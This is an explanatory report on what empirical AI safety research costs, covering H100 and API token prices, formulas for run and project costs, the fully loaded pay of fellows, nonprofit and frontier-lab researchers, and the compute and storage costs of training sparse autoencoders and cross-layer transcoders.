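# What empirical AI safety research costs in compute and in researcher pay

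## How compute and research labour are priced

Empirical AI safety research is experimental work on real models, aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers measure what a model can do, look for conditions under which it misbehaves, and examine its internal workings. AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits all do this work, and they must pay for two main inputs, which are computing power, or compute, and the time of the people who design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

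Four common methods use compute in quite different ways. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To run an agentic evaluation suite, researchers give a model a batch of multi-step tasks and tools such as a command line or a browser, then score its performance. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, such as a habit of deceiving its users, so they can study the flaw. Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves unsafely.

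Researchers buy compute in two ways. They can rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, and pay by the hour. Or they can use an application programming interface (API) to send text to a model that a company runs on its own machines, and pay by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. The choice depends only partly on price. Training a sparse autoencoder requires access to the inside of a model, so researchers need GPUs and a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the network). Outsiders who want to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models have to buy tokens, since neither company releases those models' weights.

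### Renting processors by the hour

Rented compute is priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. Eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours. A reader can find the cost of an experiment by multiplying the GPU-hours a paper reports by the hourly price of a GPU. If the paper gives only the size of the job, the reader first has to estimate the GPU-hours from the number of arithmetic operations the job required.

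That arithmetic comes in FLOP, a FLOP being one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at six FLOP per parameter (adjustable number in the network) per token of training text: two to run the text through the network, and four to work out how each parameter should change. Take an invented job of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a model of 8 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the newest but remains easy to rent and easy to find prices for. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which holds only for networks with a particular pattern of zeros in their weights.)

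No chip keeps up its peak speed through a real job, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. At 50% utilisation one H100 gets through 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 3,600 FLOP in an hour, or about 1.78 × 10¹⁸. Dividing 10²¹ by that gives about 560 GPU-hours. In general:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

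Utilisation is the least certain term in this formula. Fifty percent is a good result for a well-tuned training run. Research code written in a week and run only a handful of times often does much worse, and a model that generates text one token at a time for a single user may use only a few percent of peak. At 20% utilisation, the invented job takes 1,400 GPU-hours. A logged count of GPU-hours is therefore better evidence than one derived from FLOP.

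### What an H100 costs in late 2026

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of what benchmarks cost to run, priced H100 time at $2.50 an hour in April. That was slightly low even then. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes its price index in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index stood at $2.80 for March 2026, and the firm recorded on-demand H100s (rented at once, with no commitment) as sold out from February to April.

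Prices have fluctuated since then. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100 rate on Ornn, a platform for trading compute, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, apparently because firms that could not get newer chips used H100s instead. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed rentals at $2.74 by mid-October, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a reading of $2.95 for 28 November. These readings are not one continuous series, but they cluster around $3.

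Advertised prices are higher and vary far more. EconoTimes reported a median of $3.53 an hour across 36 listings in the same October week. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives list prices from $1.99, on a service where independent hosts rent out their machines, to $12.29 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charged $6.88 on demand, Google about $11.06, and the specialist cloud Lambda $3.99. The index of completed rentals covers only specialist clouds and gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers tend to negotiate. A small safety group probably pays closer to the list price.

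The cheapest listings also tend to be for a slower version of the chip, the H100 PCIe, which peaks at about 756 trillion FLOP per second. Runpod's standard cloud service charges $2.89 an hour for the PCIe card and $3.99 for the full-speed one. At equal utilisation, the hypothetical job needs about 735 hours on the slower card and costs $2,100 instead of $2,200, because the longer run offsets most of the saving from the lower hourly price.

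A reasonable reference price for late 2026 is $3.00 per H100-hour, up from $2.50 in April. The low case is $2.00, about the lowest open-market price for a group that accepts less dependable hosts. The high case, for a group that must use one of the big clouds for administrative or security reasons, is $7.00, roughly what Amazon charges on demand and what Azure charges for a single H100. The hypothetical job then costs about $1,700, with a range from $1,100 to $3,900.

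One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Even the later figure is well under the reference price of $3.00 for renting on demand, but the customer pays for every hour of the year, so a contract at $2.35 saves money only if the chips are in use more than 78% of the time. A research group that runs experiments in bursts, with weeks of analysis in between, will struggle to keep them that busy. The group also has reason not to lock in a price because $3.00 could soon turn out too high. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply towards the end of November.

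### Paying by the token

API providers charge one price for input tokens, the text that the customer sends, and a higher one, often four or five times as high, for output tokens, the text that the model produces. Output usually includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even where the customer never sees it. One complete attempt by an AI agent at one task is a rollout, and the cost of a batch of rollouts is:

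**cost = rollouts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

The token counts here are averages per rollout. We can check the formula against MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test in which an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions. Hugging Face reports that one pass with OpenAI's o1-preview took 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, or 1.7 million and 200,000 per rollout. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so the formula gives $1,912 plus $900, or about $2,800. The agent also trains its own models, using an A10 (a smaller Nvidia chip) for 24 hours per competition, which adds 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. The total, about $5,500, agrees with the survey's own estimate, and nearly half of it is GPU rent.

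Input outweighs output in this example by more than eight to one. The reason lies in how agents work. A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and runs it step by step) has to send the history of the task again at every step. Suppose the instructions take p tokens and each step adds a tokens, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. At step k the model reads p + (k − 1)a tokens. Over n steps the total input is:

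**np + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 2.7 million tokens in a 50-step rollout and 10.4 million in a 100-step one. Doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input but only doubles the output. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying therefore costs much more than one that fails quickly.

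Caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores its processed form of the text it has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. In 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for text read from the cache and a quarter more than the normal price for text written to it. In the 50-step rollout, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens are new, so caching on those terms cuts the input bill by about 86%. The cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but from a much lower base. The discount applies only where the text matches the stored copy from the beginning, and the copy expires within minutes unless another call arrives. If a scaffold summarises old steps to save space, it changes the text near the beginning, and the provider charges the full rate for everything after the change. Published costs may leave out caching, as Hugging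 Face's figure of $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, does.

Token prices vary far more between models than GPU prices do between clouds. The table shows list prices for a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive model from 2025, and what the MLE-Bench tokens would cost at each model's prices without caching.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 127.5 million in, 15 million out |
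|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | $0.10 | $0.40 | $19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | $3 | $15 | $608 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | $15 | $75 | $3,038 |

The last column holds the token count fixed across models, although in practice a weak model may stop early and a strong one may reason at length. All three models are also well behind the best models of December 2026. Phillips (2026) writes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged during 2026 under pressure from cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while GPU rents went up. The table therefore probably overstates today's cost for a given level of ability. It is a weaker guide to the cost of the newest model, which is often the one a safety evaluator needs to test. The token counts are more useful than the dollar figures because anyone can multiply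 them by the current list price.

When an open-weight model is suitable, researchers can either pay for it through an API or run it on rented GPUs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model, and that running it on rented GPUs lowers the price to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens. The rental figures assume that the machine is fully used. If it does useful work only a tenth of the time, the same tokens cost $1.20 to $3.50. Renting therefore suits someone with a million prompts to process overnight, while the API is likely to be cheaper for someone who sends fifty prompts and spends the afternoon reading the answers.

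### From one run to a whole project

Both formulas give a run cost, which is the compute cost of one successful training run or one pass of an evaluation. The project cost covers everything the researchers did to reach their result, including pilot runs, runs that crashed or had bugs, sweeps (repeated training with different settings to find the best), repeats to measure random variation, comparison runs on other models or methods, and hours when a rented machine was left on but idle.

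Tuning can make an experiment cost several times as much as the runs behind its published results. The Well, a benchmark from scientific machine learning rather than AI safety, has an unusually explicit procedure. Researchers test a network design by training it for 12 hours on one H100, on each of 16 datasets, at each of five learning rates (the learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each update). Hugging Face counts 80 training runs and 960 H100-hours. If only the best learning rate for each dataset goes into the final comparison, the published runs account for 192 of those hours. At the reference price of $3 per H100-hour, the published runs cost $576 and the full sweep costs $2,880, five times as much, before counting any failed runs.

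Repeated runs also multiply the cost. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so one pass is weak evidence of reliability. Hugging Face treats eight runs of each combination of model and test as the standard for a credible result. Comparing models multiplies the cost again. At $5,500 per run, testing six models on MLE-Bench three times each costs nearly $100,000. The cost of failed runs is much harder to estimate, because papers that report compute at all tend to report only the runs that worked. A project is therefore likely to cost several times the published cost of a run.

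### Compute against labour

The labour side of a project is the time people spend on it multiplied by their fully loaded cost, which is pay plus payroll taxes, benefits, office space and other overheads. Dividing one side by the other gives the compute-to-labour ratio:

**compute-to-labour ratio = project compute cost ÷ (person-hours × fully loaded cost per hour)**

A ratio of 1 means that a project spent as much on compute as on people. Suppose, for round numbers, that an hour of a researcher's time costs $100. The same money buys 33 H100-hours at the reference price, so the hypothetical job of 560 GPU-hours costs as much as about 17 hours of work, or two days. A project that used five times that much compute and 1,000 person-hours would spend $8,400 on compute and $100,000 on labour, a ratio of 0.08. At the high GPU price, the ratio would be about 0.2.

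The ratio of compute cost to researcher pay should use the compute cost of the whole project. Comparing the price of one successful run with months of salary makes compute look far cheaper than it was. The person-hours should also cover the whole project, including reading, debugging and writing up, or labour will look cheaper than it was.

AI companies and cloud providers often give researchers credits for API use or GPU time, free or below list price, and these credits don't appear in the recipient's accounts. If a project ran entirely on donated credits, its ratio of compute cost to researcher pay is zero in cash terms, however much compute it used. It makes sense to value donated compute at market price when comparing methods, and to count only cash spending when working out what a grant has to cover.

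Organisations that own their chips pose a similar problem because they pay no rent. IntuitionLabs puts the purchase price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, or 11 to 18 months of continuous rental at $3.00 an hour, excluding electricity, cooling and maintenance staff. An owner who keeps the chips busy for several years may therefore pay well under the market rate per hour. The rental price is still a fair measure of an experiment's cost, because the owner could have rented out those hours instead.

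## What a safety researcher costs an employer

The rate of $100 an hour, used to keep the ratio simple, is too low in 2026 for most full-time safety researchers outside universities. Employers pay for a good deal besides salary, and salaries differ greatly between universities and frontier labs (companies that build the most capable models). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. It is a convenient place to start because its pay ranges and tax filings are public.

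### From salary to full cost

METR (2026) lists base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 a year in its job feed for a member of technical staff, its general title for researchers and research engineers. METR posted the role in March, and its listing *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, which was on a job board in August, gave the same range, rounded. The midpoint is about $394,000, but that is only a guess at what a typical researcher there earns, because METR may hire mostly towards one end of the range.

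A US employer also pays payroll tax. In 2026 this is 6.2% of the first $184,500 of salary for Social Security, plus 1.45% of the whole salary for Medicare. On a salary of $394,000, the tax is about $17,000, or a little over 4%. On a salary below $184,500, it is 7.65%.

Employers also pay for benefits. METR's *Careers* page lists medical, dental, vision and life insurance, catered lunch and dinner, and budgets for training, equipment, commuting and wellness. METR also matches what employees pay into their retirement accounts, up to 8% of salary. Eight percent of $394,000 would be $31,500, but most employees can contribute no more than $24,500 in 2026, which limits the match to that amount. METR doesn't publish what it spends on the other benefits. A reasonable allowance is $20,000 for insurance and $10,000 for the smaller budgets. The insurance figure lies between the usual prices of individual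 and family coverage.

A desk in Berkeley at $1,300 a month and $40 of food per working day add about $25,000 a year per researcher. Management and recruiting are harder to price because they consist mostly of other people's salaries. In 2024, METR's *Head of People* advert offered $275,000 to $315,000 for someone to run hiring and staff matters. METR had about 20 people at the time, according to its *Technical Recruiter* advert, so the post cost roughly $15,000 per staff member. A manager paid $400,000 who spends half the week managing eight researchers adds $25,000 for each of them. Each researcher's share of finance, legal and IT support could plausibly be $20,000.

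| Item | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $394,000 | Midpoint of METR's range |
| Payroll tax | $17,000 | US rates for 2026 |
| Retirement match | $24,500 | METR's terms, limited by the cap on employee contributions |
| Insurance | $20,000 | Allowance |
| Other benefits | $10,000 | Allowance |
| Office and meals | $25,000 | Allowance |
| Management, recruiting, support | $60,000 | Partly from METR's adverts |
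| **Fully loaded cost** | **$550,500** | **1.4 times base pay** |

The result is at the top of the range in a common American rule of thumb, that an employee costs 1.25 to 1.4 times their salary. Employer surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics imply a multiplier of about 1.3, excluding office and management costs. The surveys find that benefits make up roughly 30% of what private employers spend on compensation, which would imply a multiplier of about 1.43, but the bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, and an annual salary already includes it.

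Neither rule works well for high salaries, because many of the extras cost the same whatever the person earns. In the table, tax and benefits alone bring the METR researcher's cost to 1.18 times base pay. With the same insurance and minor benefits, a 7.65% payroll tax and an 8% retirement match, someone on $100,000 would cost 1.46 times base pay. A budget that applies 1.4 to every salary will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of junior staff.

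### METR's accounts for 2024

ProPublica's page on METR, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, gives the main figures for 2024 from the group's Form 990, the yearly tax return that US nonprofits file. METR paid $1,118,235 to its executives and $2,962,402 in other salaries and wages, for a total of $4.08 million. Its total expenses were $8,234,524, or 2.02 times its total pay.

The true loading on METR's salaries must be lower than that. Total expenses include payroll tax, benefits and rent, which belong in the loading, but also contractors' fees and any GPU rent or API bills that METR paid itself. Contractors are labour, but they aren't on the payroll, so their fees raise total expenses without raising the salary total. The compute-to-labour ratio already counts compute separately, so including it in the loading would count it twice.

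METR had about 20 staff, so average pay was around $204,000. For a person on that salary, the table's allowances for tax, benefits, office and meals add about $85,000, bringing the total to 1.4 times salary. This excludes the table's management line because the $4.08 million already includes METR's managers and recruiters. Staff therefore account for about $5.8 million of the $8.2 million, leaving about $2.5 million for contractors, compute, travel and everything else. The estimate depends on a rounded headcount from late in the year, and METR's benefits may have been less generous then.

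Six of the eleven people whose pay METR itemised in the filing also received a total of $457,601 from a related organisation. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal its surplus for the year, so its accounts started from zero, and the related organisation's payments were probably left over from the changeover. Adding the $457,601 to both pay and expenses lowers the ratio slightly, to 1.9.

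These expenses would not include any donated compute credits, so the ratio of 2.02 gives an upper limit on METR's cash spending on compute, but not on how much compute it used.

### Pay for five kinds of researcher

Fellowships are now a common way into the field. Anthropic pays its research fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in the UK or C$4,300 in Canada, plus benefits that vary by country. Placements are full-time and last four months, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total stipend at a little over $65,000. The US stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, close to METR's average pay in 2024. Fellows also get a compute allowance, which doesn't count as pay.

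University researchers earn far less. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised posts for research associates, who usually have a recent doctorate, at £45,505 to £51,465. It advertised senior research associate posts at £57,000 to £58,482. Employer's national insurance (a British payroll tax of 15% on salary above £5,000) brings the cost of a research associate in the middle of the range to about £55,000. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, that is $73,000, or about $40 an hour, before pension, office and management costs.

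PhD students are paid even less. The standard UK research council stipend was £20,780 in 2025–26, or about $15 an hour over a full working year. American stipends are generally higher, and a grant often also has to cover the student's tuition. Universities also charge grants for overheads, often at more than half of direct costs in the United States, so a student can cost a funder much more than the stipend.

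The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, sits between universities and the Bay Area. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed at the end of September 2026, covers research scientists and engineers who attack the safeguards of frontier models. It gives five pay levels:

| Level | Total salary | Of which base salary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 |
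| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 |

The remainder is a technical allowance, a civil service term for what UK AISI's *Careers* page says staff receive as ordinary pay. AISI adds a pension contribution of 28.97% to the base salary only, which comes to £17,900 at level 5. Applying the percentage to a full salary of £110,000 would give £31,900, which is £14,000 too high. With the pension contribution and national insurance of £15,750, a level 5 researcher on £110,000 costs about £144,000, or $191,000, before office and management. Adding $85,000 for office and management, the same as in Berkeley and probably generous, brings the total to around $276,000, half the cost of the METR researcher.

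A London fellow's stipend is equivalent to £120,000 a year, more than AISI pays at level 5, so a fellow isn't necessarily cheap labour for a funder. But the fellowship lasts only four months and doesn't come with AISI's pension.

Among nonprofits, METR is probably near the top of the market. Its careers page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, and it is open to paying well above the posted range for exceptional researchers. It offers some specialists even more. In August 2026, METR advertised a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, who would investigate incidents inside AI companies. A nonprofit in a cheaper city, or one that doesn't compete with the labs for the same applicants, could pay much less.

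For a frontier lab, the best recent evidence comes from the updated prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) uses it to put the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month, or $1.28 million a year. The figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and covers all staff, including sales and administration. Researchers probably cost more than the average.

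### Why equity makes lab pay uncertain

Most of that $1.28 million is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reports that personnel costs for the quarter included $1.1 billion in equity and $0.6 billion in salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. At that rate, each of the 5,300 employees costs an average of about $830,000 a year in equity and $450,000 in cash.

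A nonprofit can't match the equity, but the cash part is close to what METR spends on a researcher. Base pay, tax and benefits in the METR table come to $465,500. The comparison is inexact because it sets Anthropic's whole staff against METR's technical staff, but it supports METR's description of its salaries.

Equity is hard to value even in principle. Under US accounting rules, a company estimates what shares are worth when it grants them and spreads that amount over the period in which the employee earns them. If the share price rises tenfold, the recorded cost of the grant stays the same. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2024 may hold shares worth many times their recorded cost, and would consider their current value when deciding whether to leave.

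The estimates had little evidence behind them because there had been no public market for Anthropic's stock, as the company's October registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), confirms. On 3 November, Kabir wrote of a potential valuation of $1.5 trillion. Eight days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) linked to a report that the company was aiming for $1.02 trillion. The same shares would be worth about a third less at the second valuation.

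Using the headcount at the end of the quarter introduces a smaller error. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so its average headcount during the quarter was below 5,300. If growth was steady, the average was nearer 4,700, and the annual cost per person was about $1.45 million.

Whether to include donation matching is also debatable. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, notes about $2 billion of charges for it in the same quarter. That is more than the entire personnel bill, so the bill must not include it. If the matching is a perk of employment, it adds another $377,000 per employee for that quarter. This report leaves it out because one large quarterly charge is a poor guide to a normal year.

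### Three reference costs

The table gives a reference cost for a fellow, a nonprofit researcher and a frontier-lab researcher. After holidays and sick leave, the two employees work 1,840 hours a year (46 weeks of 40 hours). The fellow's annual figure is for 52 paid weeks, since a four-month placement allows little time off. The last column gives the number of H100-hours, at $3.00 each, that the cost of one hour of the person's time would buy.

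| Researcher | Per year | Per week | Per hour | Range per year | H100-hours per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | $260,000 | $5,000 | $125 | $200,000–$340,000 | 42 |
| Nonprofit researcher | $550,000 | $12,000 | $300 | $350,000–$660,000 | 100 |
| Frontier-lab researcher | $1.4 million | $30,000 | $760 | $535,000–$2.2 million | 250 |

The fellow's $5,000 a week consists of the $3,850 stipend, about $295 of payroll tax if the fellow counts as an employee, $385 for insurance and $480 for a desk and meals. It excludes the mentor's time, which is counted in the project's labour cost at the mentor's own rate. The low end of the range is the stipend alone, and the high end is the $5,000 plus about $1,500 for two hours a week of a frontier-lab researcher's time.

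The low case for the nonprofit researcher is METR's average pay in 2024 plus the allowances for benefits, office and management. The high case uses the top of METR's current pay range. The cost will be below $350,000 at some nonprofits, particularly outside the Bay Area.

The frontier-lab figure adds $85,000 for office and management to Anthropic's average cash and equity. Its low case leaves out equity, and its high case assumes twice the average equity. This range can't be narrowed well from company-wide accounts. Which end to use depends partly on the purpose. A lab deciding how to use its researchers' time should include equity, because its shareholders bear that cost, while a funder comparing cash budgets should leave it out. A frontier-lab researcher and a METR researcher cost about the same in cash.

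Hourly rates are the least reliable of the three measures because many researchers work more than 40 hours a week. At 50 hours, the nonprofit researcher costs $240 an hour instead of $300, although the employer pays the same amount each week. If a paper or grant report gives a project's length in weeks or months, the weekly rate is safer to use.

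## The cost of training sparse autoencoders

For every token, a language model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits this list into features and learns to rebuild the list from them. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Many features track something a person can recognise, such as French slang or Python code.

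To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run a language model over a large body of text to collect activations, which they either store or feed straight into training. They train the autoencoder, repeat the training at several levels of sparsity, and then have another language model label each feature. The largest cost can be collection, storage, training or labelling, depending on the scale of the project.

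### The arithmetic of one dictionary

Collecting activations takes two FLOP per parameter per token, since the model only reads the text. Researchers who want a single layer can stop the model there, so the parameters above that layer don't count. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, and each has one weight for every pairing of an activation with a feature. Training costs the usual six FLOP per weight per token, which gives:

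**collection FLOP = 2 × model parameters used × tokens**

**training FLOP = 12 × activation width × features × tokens**

Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has activations 2,304 numbers wide, and reaching its middle layer uses about 1 billion parameters. Running Gemma to that layer and training the SAE take equal compute when the SAE has about 72,000 features. Running Gemma takes more if the SAE has fewer features. With a million features, training the SAE takes 14 times as much compute as running Gemma.

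We can check the training formula against a timing from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process one batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,072 features, at 50.8% utilisation. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and the utilisation gives 2.25 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 2.31 × 10¹³ FLOP.

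### One SAE on one GPU

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives timings for training SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a single H100. An SAE with 262,144 features took 0.127 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, and at larger sizes the time was proportional to the number of features. If that also holds at smaller sizes, an SAE with 131,072 features would process 100 million tokens in 26 minutes. Running Gemma to supply the activations would add about 14 minutes at the same utilisation (24%), for a total of 40 minutes and $2.

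Research runs are usually longer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 3 H100-hours ($9) to train an SAE on 300 million tokens and 12 ($36) to train one on 1.5 billion. Small SAEs trained on synthetic data, with no language model to run, took 20 to 30 minutes each.

Costs can also vary for reasons other than the amount of computation. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours for an SAE on a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 352 for one on a model of 1.5 billion, using the same text. Both ran on A100s, which have about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the equivalent cost on H100s is around $110 and $330. By the formula, the SAE on the smaller model should have cost less. Its training ran on eight GPUs instead of four, and they may have spent much of their time waiting for data.

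Researchers train several SAEs at different sparsity levels. An SAE with fewer active features is easier to interpret but reconstructs the activations less accurately, and there is no agreed way to choose the best compromise. Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, but the total is over 2,000 when all the sparsity levels are counted, so training at several levels multiplied the training cost by about five.

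Testing adds to the cost of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* lists training and evaluation runs totalling about 200 H100-hours, or $600, with roughly half of that spent on evaluation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the H200, an H100 with more memory. That is at least $3,000 to $3,600, excluding exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers.

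### Dictionaries that span several layers

An SAE shows what is in a layer's activations, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates part of that computation. It takes the input to a layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately, and uses sparse features to predict the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these features to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

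Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, estimated what this would cost for two Gemma models, based on their experience at Anthropic. Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,844 hours. At $3.00 an hour, the two jobs would cost $630 and $11,500. At April's $2.50, they would have cost $525 and $9,600.

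A small change to the training formula reproduces both estimates. In a model with many layers, a feature writes to about half of them on average, which makes the decoder that many times larger than the encoder:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × activation width × features × (1 + layers ÷ 2) × tokens**

This comes within 3% of Anthropic's figure in both cases. Running Gemma itself adds about 1%. The 9B job takes 18 times as much compute as the 2B job, although the model is only about 3.5 times as large, because the formula multiplies the number of features, tokens and layers by the activation width, and all four are larger in the 9B job.

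Fifty percent utilisation is optimistic for most groups. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, which comes to $410. The job needed 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula, so the chips ran at about 7% of peak if the run went through the data once. At that utilisation, Anthropic's two jobs would cost about $4,500 and $81,000. Larger dictionaries usually raise utilisation, so the true cost for an academic group probably lies between the 7% and 50% estimates.

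### A complete suite

Gemma Scope is the best-documented attempt to train SAEs on every layer of a model. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three places in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model, for a total of more than 30 million features. They used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 35,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. That would cost $106,000 at the reference price, $71,000 at the low price and $248,000 at the high price. Google used its own TPUs, so these figures are not what it actually paid.

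Applying the training formula to every SAE in the release, at five sparsity levels each, gives 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. This is so close to the reported total that the total probably covers little besides the released SAEs, so the whole project must have used more compute. About half of the compute for the released SAEs went to those with 131,072 features at every site in Gemma 2 9B.

Storage could easily have cost more than compute. Amazon's standard cloud storage has a list price of about $0.021 per gigabyte per month at this volume. Twenty pebibytes is about 21 million gigabytes as Amazon counts them, so storage would cost $440,000 a month and exceed the $106,000 compute cost after about a week.

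Lieberum and colleagues found that, at their own costs, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. At list prices, storage costs more. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 83 H100-hours, or $250, and one pass produces the activations for every layer. Storing the activations from one site in one layer takes about 100 tebibytes, which costs $72 a day, or $720 for 10 days. Google no doubt pays less for its disks than Amazon charges for storage, and the team says the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure, but the gap between the team's finding and the list prices is large.

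Storing activations let DeepMind retrain any SAE whenever it wanted. Running Gemma separately for each of the 2,000 SAEs would have added roughly $140,000 in compute costs, more than the cost of training the SAEs. A group that rents its equipment would do better to run the model once and feed the activations to several SAEs at the same time, if it knows in advance which settings it wants.

Compression helps at smaller scales. Draye and colleagues' activations would have filled about 20 terabytes uncompressed and cost $460 a month to store, slightly more than they would have paid to rent the GPUs. They reduced this to 4 terabytes, or about $90 a month, by storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the result. Using 8-bit numbers introduced an error of 12.5% in the reconstructed activations.

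| Job | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $3.00 | Source of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, 131,072 features, 100 million tokens | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 | $2 | Goodfire's timings, scaled |
| One SAE, 1.5 billion tokens | not stated | 12 | $36 | Measured |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Llama-3.2-1B | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 136 | $410 | Measured |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 | Anthropic's estimate |
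| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Gemma Scope, without storage | 6.3 × 10²² | 35,000 | $106,000 | Converted at 50% utilisation |

### Ways to cut the cost

SAEs cost more to train when they cover more of a model and when the model is larger. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several sites within it, and a larger model has more layers, wider activations and more features to find. Dictionaries that span layers cost even more. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a naive implementation their cost grows with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder links every pair of layers. The Gemma Scope 2 suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has dictionaries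 that join four layers for all five sizes, but full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest.

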